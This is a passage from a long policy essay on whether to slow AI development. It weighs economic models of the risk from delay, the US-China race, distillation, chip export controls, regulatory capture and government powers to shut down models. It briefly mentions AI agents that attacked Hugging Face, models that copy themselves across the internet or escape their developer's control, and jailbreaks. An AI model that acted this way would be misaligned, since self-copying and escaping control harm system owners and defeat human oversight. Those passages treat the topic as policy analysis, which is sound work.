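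Consent is a good reason for public decision-making, but it does not automatically favour delay, because dying people cannot consent to a slowdown either. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so policies that give extra weight to the worst off could favour speed. He also rejects the idea that people need no more than about 70 good years, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

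The poor might not share the benefits. Suppose a tenth of people received 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40. The average would be 176 years, and launching would still pass Bostrom's simplest test at any risk below 77 percent, although nine people in ten would bear that risk without benefiting. Some readers also worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, which a calculation of life expectancy leaves out. These objections make high risks harder to justify even to people who care only about those now living.

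People might also live longer without superintelligence. If new medicine cut the death rate to about 0.07 percent a year as soon as AI was nearly ready, Bostrom finds that people facing a 50 percent risk should pause for 6.3 years, compared with 1.3 years in the scenario above. He agreed with readers that progress in longevity research, or in preserving bodies after death for later revival, would be a reason to wait longer. But he treats such breakthroughs as a separate scenario and never estimates how likely they are. If they are reasonably likely within a few decades, his main results overstate the harm from delay.

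### Growth and the value of staying alive

Longer life is only one of the possible benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in an economics journal in 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk:

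growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six times what an average person consumes in a year. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, society should stop once this ratio reaches ten. With a 2 percent risk, the limit is five, and since the ratio is already above that, society should never start.

How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called *gamma*. When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When it is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. At a gamma of 1, society in Jones's example should use the AI for 40 years, multiplying consumption by 55 and accepting a 33 percent chance of extinction. At a gamma of 2, it should stop after four and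 a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

A second model treats the danger as a single gamble at the start. It also lets AI halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years:

| Highest risk worth taking in Jones's model | Gamma about 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
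| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

At a gamma of 2, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7 percent, because more wealth adds little to the lives of people who are already comfortable. Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way. By Jones's formula, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if growth stayed at its usual 2 percent.

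Jones's formulas can also be used to work out whether delay is worthwhile, though he does not address that question. With a gamma of 2, a 20 percent risk, 10 percent growth and half the usual death rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, less than half the figure in the break-even calculation above. The figure is lower mainly because AI extends lives much less in Jones's model than in Bostrom's, so people lose less by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to Jones's model. He later found an error in the code, and the corrected version shows that society should pause in some cases.

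A lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, can reduce or increase the extinction risk worth accepting from AI. If AI only makes people richer, they should accept less risk, because extinction would destroy more of what they value. When Jones lowers the discount rate at a gamma of 2, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7 to 3 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent.

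The 91 percent figure should not be given much weight. It comes from adding up benefits over an almost unlimited future in which a lower death rate keeps the population growing faster. Jones also treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. People who think extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should accept a lower risk than any of his figures.

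### When mistakes are hard to undo

Jones and Bostrom mostly treat AI as something society switches on all at once. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly a new technology should spread through the economy if it might be harmful. In their model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, but the longer none happens, the less likely one ever will. If a disaster happens, some industries will be unable to switch back.

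An industry should adopt the technology when its immediate gain exceeds

The expected loss per year from a disaster is (chance that a disaster is coming) × (yearly rate at which it would strike) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss if that happens).

In their example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. When it arrives, half of the industries using the new technology cannot stop using it and suffer damage worth one to five times their output. The new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years. By their formula, even the safest industries should wait about 18 years before adopting the new technology.

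How long to wait depends heavily on whether adoption can be reversed. If only a tenth of industries would be unable to stop using the technology, instead of half, the same formula has the first industries adopting it after about six years and the last after about 22. Schools could probably drop a bad tutoring program, though Acemoglu and Lensman worry that language models may be hard to remove from education once pupils depend on them. Nobody could recall a model that had copied itself across the internet, or a virus that someone had built with its help.

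A faster-improving technology should sometimes spread more slowly. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth makes the distant future so valuable that people lose relatively little by waiting a few years to protect it. When the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster improvement justifies quicker adoption instead.

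The 40 and 60 years are not a realistic timetable for AI. The calculation works only if growth stays below the 4 percent discount rate, so it can't be applied to the 10 percent growth that Jones considers. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly from use, some early adoption is worthwhile, preferably where mistakes are easy to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman accept this and leave it for later work.

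Their finding about companies is probably more useful. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and may start in an industry where it does the most harm to everyone else. They suggest taxing each use by the amount of harm the company ignores. If regulators cannot set a separate tax for each industry, they could ban the technology in the most dangerous ones until the risk looks low enough. Hospitals could then use AI to read scans long before power companies could use it to run the grid. But their model covers only the use of AI, so these policies would not protect against a dangerous AI system that escapes while a company is still developing it.

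### What people could gain from existing models meanwhile

A limit on training new models would leave existing ones available. Companies, hospitals and laboratories could keep finding uses for them, so a slowdown might mean losing much less than the full value of advanced AI.

This is a good argument when the benefit being delayed is economic growth. By Jones's formulas, with a gamma of 2, a 1 percent risk and no effect on lifespans, postponing 10 percent growth by a year is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If better use of existing models supplied part of that growth in the meantime, an even smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay. A long slowdown would be harder on poor countries, where extra income does much more for people's health and comfort. For the same reason, Jones expects people with low incomes to be more willing to accept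 risk in exchange for growth.

Existing models help much less with radical life extension. If hospitals and drug developers used them so well that the world's death rate fell by a tenth during a year's pause, that would save about 6 million lives. But the reduction in risk needed to justify the pause would fall only from 0.65 to 0.58 percentage points, because nine tenths of the people whom superintelligence might have saved would still die during the pause. Anyone who expects superintelligence to end ageing soon is therefore right to think that delay would lead to many deaths, however well people use existing models.

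The loss from delay could be smaller if discovering treatments is not the slowest step in getting them to patients. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* itself expresses doubt that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and reach people around the world. If those steps always took ten years, a treatment discovered a year later would still arrive a year later. But if governments used a slowdown to expand trials, speed up approvals and build factories, each year of delay might set treatments back by less than a year.

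How much benefit a limit delays also depends on which models it covers. Jones noted in 2023 that researchers were already using AI to predict protein shapes, discover drugs and interpret medical images. A reader of Bostrom's paper argued that people could get very ambitious benefits from AI without building autonomous systems that can do everything, and Bostrom sees some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed up longevity research. A rule that slowed general-purpose agents but left specialised medical models alone would keep more of the benefit than one that slowed both. It would not keep all of it, because some discoveries may need the general reasoning that makes the most capable models dangerous.

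## Whether slowing the leaders would hand the lead to someone less careful

The comparison between delay and catastrophe depends on the assumption that when the leading companies wait, the most capable AI is delayed too. Opponents of a slowdown doubt this. They expect Chinese companies to continue, so that the same technology would arrive only a little later, under a government they trust less.

Trump's version of the argument is that whoever wins AI wins. In June 2026, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). "So really, every month counts," he concluded, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led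 coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes how a country with much better AI might hack into its rival's banks and wipe out people's savings. The rival could not hack back, because the attacker would also have better AI defending it, and would be unlikely to respond with nuclear weapons.

If this argument is right, a careful leader makes the world more dangerous by slowing down. The argument depends on four assumptions: the lead is small enough to lose, Chinese developers would not slow down if American ones did, Chinese developers would be less careful than American ones, and being ahead brings lasting power.

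### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead differ mainly because they rely on different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about 8 months behind (CAISI, 2026). On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked only 2 months behind.

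CAISI's figure is probably the better guide, since CAISI committed to its tests in advance and kept some of them private. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, also found that Chinese models were further behind on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six). Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that he suspects Chinese labs "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

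The gap may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one widely used index, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It suggests that the gap could reach nine months. The index's methods had recently changed, so some of the difference may come from the new tests.

These figures show how long ago American models were at China's present level. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, that is different from how long China will need to reach the present American level. If American progress has doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, a rival moving at the old speed would need 14 months to match seven months of American progress.

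There is no agreement on how many months of lead would make slowing down safe. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and getting no clear answer. Qian also doubts that China has hidden advantages that would soon close the gap. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian worries that, without an agreed threshold, "get ahead first" can become a permanent excuse for doing nothing. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the present lead is large enough.

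### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale, training their own models on the answers. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had traced 16 million such exchanges to three Chinese companies. By September, Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert copying on this scale. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

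In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk used estimates of this dependence to work out how an American slowdown would affect China. The most important estimate comes from the Institute for Progress. It calculates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, which should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, and that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch AI observes.

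Capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time compute doubles. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling is worth 13/4, or 3.25 months:

lead from compute = 3.25 months × log₂(American compute / Chinese compute)

Recovering 6.5 months by copying is therefore like having four times as many chips.

ChinaTalk thinks the true benefit is somewhat larger, because Chinese labs also gain from following in other ways. They can buy training data for much less a few months after American labs did, adopt methods that others have already paid to test, and pick up ideas from published research or gossip. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an example from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of these advantages.

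Experience at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, supports the idea that copying helps companies keep up. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would stop distilling other companies' models and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result.

However, the size of the effect is uncertain. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent. Under the formula, that ratio of about 5 would produce a lead of only eight months, leaving about one month for copying to explain. This ratio compares whole countries, while the other compares leading labs, so the estimate depends heavily on what is counted. Beren (2026) also argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that labs use copied answers mostly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which it practises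 tasks that a computer can check, and that most of the improvement comes from this practice. Beren adds that Chinese experts could write the preparatory material themselves if they had to, though it would cost more.

### What different slowdowns would do to the gap

Most of the safety rules that American legislators had proposed by 2025 would hardly affect the race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that the testing those bills require might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a frontier model. People at AI labs told him that the full cost, including delay, might be ten times higher, or 1 percent of the training cost. He allows another 1 percent for the next round of rules. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold, which by the formula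 above would shorten the American lead by about three days.

Alexander's argument is convincing for disclosure and testing, but it doesn't cover pacing, which would cost far more than 2 percent. He also accepts that other kinds of regulation could do real damage. His example is a Colorado law that makes schools, hospitals and small businesses check every year whether their use of AI is discriminatory, which could put many of them off using it.

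A deliberate slowdown shortens the American lead. If China keeps its present speed, American labs can delay their own progress by about seven months before China catches up, whether they stop completely or spread the delay over several years. If Chinese labs depend on American ones as much as ChinaTalk estimates, the limit is closer to 13 or 14 months, because they could match the last American model by copying but would have to surpass it on their own. That is probably the upper end, since they would keep what they had copied and could build on it. By these figures, without China's cooperation, the United States might manage one of the extra years Amodei wants, but not two.

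ChinaTalk first considers a slowdown that limits inputs, such as compute. Its effect depends on how much copying helps Chinese labs as the gap narrows. Copying might remain worth 6.5 months to them until they draw level, or it might always recover half of the lead.

| Share of present compute that American labs may use | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
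|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |
| A tenth | 2.2 months | None | 1.1 months |

(These figures apply the Institute for Progress's estimates to hypothetical limits. They show where the gap would settle, not how quickly it would get there.)

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. The table supports this if inputs are cut by about half. If they are cut by three quarters, whether the United States keeps any lead depends on an untested assumption about copying.

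A ban on using AI to automate AI research would work differently, because it would limit the speed of progress. Suppose automation doubles that speed, American labs give it up, and Chinese labs acquire it seven months later. If the American lead is worth seven months of ordinary progress, it would stay the same for the first seven months, then shrink by a month every month and be gone after 14 months. Chinese labs might gain less than this, because they have fewer chips to run automated researchers on. Still, a limit like this is riskier for the leader than a one-off cut in compute, and it needs an end date or a way to get China to join.

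In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies develop models at the same pace but must wait longer to release them. ChinaTalk estimates that American labs already hold their best models back about two months longer than Chinese labs do, so the gap between released models is about seven months but the true gap is about nine. Waiting another six months would not shrink the true gap. If Chinese labs can advance only by learning from released American models, the true gap would grow to 15 months and the gap between released models would stay at seven. If they don't need American models at all, the true gap would stay at nine months and the gap between released models would shrink to one.

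This makes delayed release look like the safer choice in the race with China. But delaying release does much less to reduce the danger inside companies, where the Hugging Face attack began, and a longer delay would give thieves more time to steal a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

American companies are now trying to stop distillation. If they succeed, Chinese labs could no longer copy their models and an American slowdown would no longer slow those labs, which would undermine ChinaTalk's case. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Coding is especially hard to protect, because customers have to see what the model does on their computers even if its reasoning is hidden.

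Successful defences would do little to weaken the case for a slowdown of about a year. Chinese labs would fall further behind, and the time they needed to pass a stationary frontier would still depend on their own speed. Over a longer slowdown, however, defences may eventually make those labs more dangerous competitors by forcing them to develop their own methods. Zhang thinks distillation can close the gap but makes it hard to overtake the leader, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares it to the Soviet Union's copying of American chips, which kept Soviet industry in second place.

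### What chip controls have achieved

The American lead depends mostly on chips, so export controls affect how long the United States can slow down without losing it. Since 2019, the US and Dutch governments have stopped ASML, the only company that builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, from selling them to China. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned selling China the fast memory that AI chips need. Policy on the chips themselves has been less steady. President Biden tightened the limits repeatedly to keep China as far behind as possible, while Trump has used them as leverage in negotiations, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. In January 2026, his administration allowed Nvidia to sell China one of its top chips, the H200.

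The controls have held back Chinese chipmaking. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026. The company relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

Chinese developers still get American chips in other ways. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, some with false labels. Renting is the largest channel. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

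Enforcement can close some of these channels. After the US government threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere. More direct evidence came late in 2026, when the US Department of Commerce tightened the rules on renting. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, and that Asian data centres had spare capacity. This is one company's reported delay, and it came during the crackdown on distillation, so it is hard to tell how much of any wider gap is due to chips.

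Anthropic, which would profit from weaker Chinese competition, thinks tighter controls and less distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the formula above, ending distillation alone would restore a lead of 13 months. If Chinese labs also had to rely on chips made in China, the compute ratio might approach 50, which would give a lead of about 18 months. A lead of 24 months would require a ratio of about 170, so the top of Anthropic's range looks optimistic.

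The usual objection to controls is that they encourage China to develop its own chips, and they probably do speed this up. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Jensen Huang, who would profit from the sales, wants to sell China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology. But lifting controls would not stop Chinese chipmaking. When the United States allowed sales of the H200, Beijing wanted to protect its own chip industry and told its AI companies to hold off buying it. Alexander reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up. Controls therefore seem to help with a slowdown in the next few years but to make China a stronger competitor later.

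They also make international cooperation harder, because they feed the Chinese government's suspicion of American motives.

### Models that no government can recall

Most Chinese developers publish their best models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download the model, run it and remove its safeguards, and no government can withdraw it. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes how permissive licences and low prices have spread Chinese models around the world.

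Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's general index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AISI concludes defenders have only a short time to prepare before anyone can use today's best hacking abilities without the safeguards. An American limit can't affect models that people have already downloaded, but it could delay more capable ones if their developers learn from American models.

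Publishing a model's weights does not always let everyone run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, is so large that running it takes advanced chips in data centres, and American companies make almost all of those chips, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Governments could therefore still restrict who runs the largest open models at scale. But restrictions on American models can push customers towards Chinese ones. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Zhipu announced a cheap open-weight model the next day.

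### Whether Chinese developers would be less careful

There is some evidence that Chinese companies take fewer precautions against misuse. When British and American government testers asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to carry out cyberattacks, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In one of ten attempts, it completed a full attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The results appeared in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights.

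The test does not show that Chinese companies are more careless in general. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the test did not compare safeguards. The American models were also much more capable. The best completed an average of 28.5 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. Safeguards against misuse are only part of being careful, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company. A fair comparison would need evidence on how Chinese companies supervise their models internally, which is harder for outsiders to get.

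Chinese officials object more to how Amodei framed the danger than to the idea of safety rules. The foreign ministry warned against fearmongering, Wu and Cao (2026) reported in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*. A day later, it called for a broadly agreed global framework and said that a few countries or companies could not produce an effective solution alone, according to *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that some countries use national security as a cover to deny others advanced technology, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*.

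Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's proposals can have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property. But he thinks a measure becomes competition policy if it is really judged by whether it delays China. He thinks the disagreement is over who writes the safety rules and how those rules affect development. He would begin with a few dangers that neither country wants and both can verify.

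Chinese company founders have talked more about catching up than about slowing down. In June, before Amodei's essay, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie told Musk that China would match Fable 5 by the end of the year, according to *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026). DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it became more original. Given these ambitions, Chinese companies are unlikely to stop just because American ones do, though a lack of chips and models to copy could still slow them down.

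### Whether being first is decisive

A lead of a few months is decisive only if AI can turn it into lasting power before the rival catches up. Aschenbrenner expects something like this because he thinks AI will speed up its own development. The Chinese government seems to be planning to compete on how widely AI is used. In testimony to a US House committee, Chan describes China's national programmes for putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. Alexander argues that China hopes to win with slightly worse models that it uses much more widely. If AI brings power mainly through wide use, a slowdown in training would hurt the United States only a little, and less than rules that discourage ordinary businesses from using AI.

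If superintelligence does bring decisive power, it matters even more whether the winner can control it, because a government that builds it first but can't control it hasn't won anything. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a healthy lead partly so that it could use some of that lead to work on safety, so he and Amodei disagree more about when to start using a lead than about its purpose.

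The choice depends on how likely China is to take the lead and how much more dangerous that would be. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if American labs race and stay ahead, 15 percent if they slow down and stay ahead, and 30 percent if they slow down and China overtakes them. With q as the chance of being overtaken, slowing down lowers the risk if

15(1 − q) + 30q < 20,

or if q is below one third. Someone who also thinks Chinese leadership without a catastrophe would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe should accept a chance of only about 23 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a short slowdown and a long one deserve different answers. By ChinaTalk's estimates, q is probably low for a delay of a few months, and it rises quickly once the delay goes beyond a year.

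## How regulation can itself raise danger, and what other technologies show

Rules that slow AI development could leave people less safe even if no foreign rival took advantage of the slowdown. Big companies might shape the rules to keep out competitors, and officials with the power to stop a model might misuse that power. A limit meant to keep dangerous tools from attackers could also keep them from defenders. These worries are older than AI, and economists have measured what happened when governments tried to control other risky technologies.

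### Rules written by the companies they bind

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could fly where and did not let in a single new major carrier in 40 years. It adds that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit much more easily than a startup can. Scott Alexander estimates that safety testing would cost $25 million, which is trivial for a frontier developer but a quarter of the funds of a startup that has raised $100 million.

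In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) argues, more cynically, that a moratorium could serve the AI companies themselves. In this account, customers can switch chatbots easily, so each company has to keep paying for new models to keep them. The companies would like to stop, but an agreement between rivals to do so is illegal and would leave the market to Chinese open-weight models. A government that believed in superintelligence could solve both problems by suspending competition law and banning the Chinese models.

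*Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites Doctorow alongside an unlikely ally, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, for the warning that intervention could mainly protect the companies already on top. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, had called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. Masnick (2026) doubts that they speak for small companies, since Marc Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. But the worry isn't confined to Anthropic's rivals. Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, also fears an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*

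Doctorow and Gan describe the companies' incentives in similar ways. In both accounts, companies spend heavily to take customers from one another, and all of them would gain by stopping together. Doctorow thinks the danger is hype, while Gan includes it in the model. The fact that pacing would be profitable is therefore not evidence against it. The profit does give companies a reason to ask for longer or broader limits than safety requires, and a ban on open models far behind the frontier would be a good reason for suspicion.

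The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework for a federal law would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or its yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company just over the revenue threshold would pay Alexander's $25 million out of $500 million, or 5 percent, which is a nuisance but would not keep anyone out. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei told critics Anthropic tries to write proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage.

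Revenue-based exemptions may protect startups less than intended. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) notes that startups dispute that these exemptions spare them the burden of regulation. One likely reason is that large customers copy legal standards into their contracts, which the law firm Baker Botts expects to happen with AI rules.

A better safeguard may be to let an AI regulator judge whether a model is dangerous, but give it no say over whether the market needs another developer. US airline regulation was divided in this way. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled routes and fares, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was responsible for safety. After Congress began to remove the Board's powers in 1978, new airlines entered, fares fell, and flying kept getting safer.

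Companies can also use their influence to make rules too weak. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a competing House bill and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were so new (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Strict and lax rules can both suit the company that drafted them, so anyone worried about capture needs to look at what a rule requires.

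### A few people who can switch a model off

The American government showed in June 2026 how much power it already has over AI companies. *AI #173* reports that Amazon told the Trump administration about a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials telephoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. They then imposed export controls, and Anthropic lost the use of its two best models. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

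The officials did not have to convince a judge before acting, though they may have been right about the jailbreak. The same administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. A government with this power could use it to punish a company for its politics or to favour a competitor. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, according to an article on Freedom Bunker.

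But officials did all this without an AI safety law. If Congress doesn't pass one, they still have the power, with fewer conditions on its use. Anthropic's draft would have let only the Commerce Department act, and only by asking a federal judge. The government would have had to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

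These conditions would make an arbitrary shutdown harder, but they would also delay a justified one. The harm from delay depends on the hazard. If a model carries a risk of 0.1 percent a month, ten days of legal argument add about 0.03 percentage points of risk. If it is already copying itself onto other people's computers, ten days could be far too long. One compromise would be an emergency order that expires within days unless a judge extends it.

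Limits on release can also concentrate power inside companies. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said in November that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than any they had shipped. A rule that stopped companies from selling such models but not from using them would leave the strongest AI to a handful of firms and perhaps a list of approved customers. Such a rule could also weaken the industry financially. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), notes that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of restricted release cuts into that revenue.

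Outside evaluators are supposed to keep companies and officials honest, but the evaluators must themselves be trusted. In Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties.

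### Tools that defenders need too

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their own software first. By Anthropic's account, the model found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

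The chosen defenders therefore had a head start of about two months. As an invented example, suppose they maintain 60 percent of the software that matters and fix a quarter of its remaining flaws each month. After two months they have fixed 44 percent of the flaws in their own software, or 26 percent of the total. If the group maintained 90 percent of the software, it would have fixed 39 percent of the total. If it stayed the same size but had six months, it would have fixed 49 percent. Admitting more defenders can therefore do almost as much good as waiting much longer.

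Admitting more people also makes a leak more likely, and Freedom Bunker reports that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on its first day. A small hospital or a volunteer programmer who had not been admitted had to wait. There is no reliable count of the attacks that the head start prevented. To provide it, Anthropic gave up what Amodei called "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

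The June shutdown served defenders less well. Companies that used Fable 5 to look for flaws lost access for nearly three weeks, while attackers using another developer's model were unaffected. A restriction helps defenders when they have access and attackers do not, so officials who impose one in an emergency should have a way to restore access for trusted defenders.

Government restrictions have made technology less secure before. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how the US government tried to limit cryptography in the 1990s. Export rules led American companies to build deliberately weak encryption into products for foreigners. Some web software continued to support it, and in 2015, well over a decade after the restriction had lost its purpose, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using it, which put Americans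 at risk too.

### Building up defences instead of holding back models

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think both the AI companies and their fiercest critics pay too much attention to what models can do. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend on people and organisations, which will change more slowly. They would reform institutions and spend much more on resilience, which RAND (2026) also wants to make the central goal of AI policy. Examples of resilience include screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping a power grid able to run without its computers.

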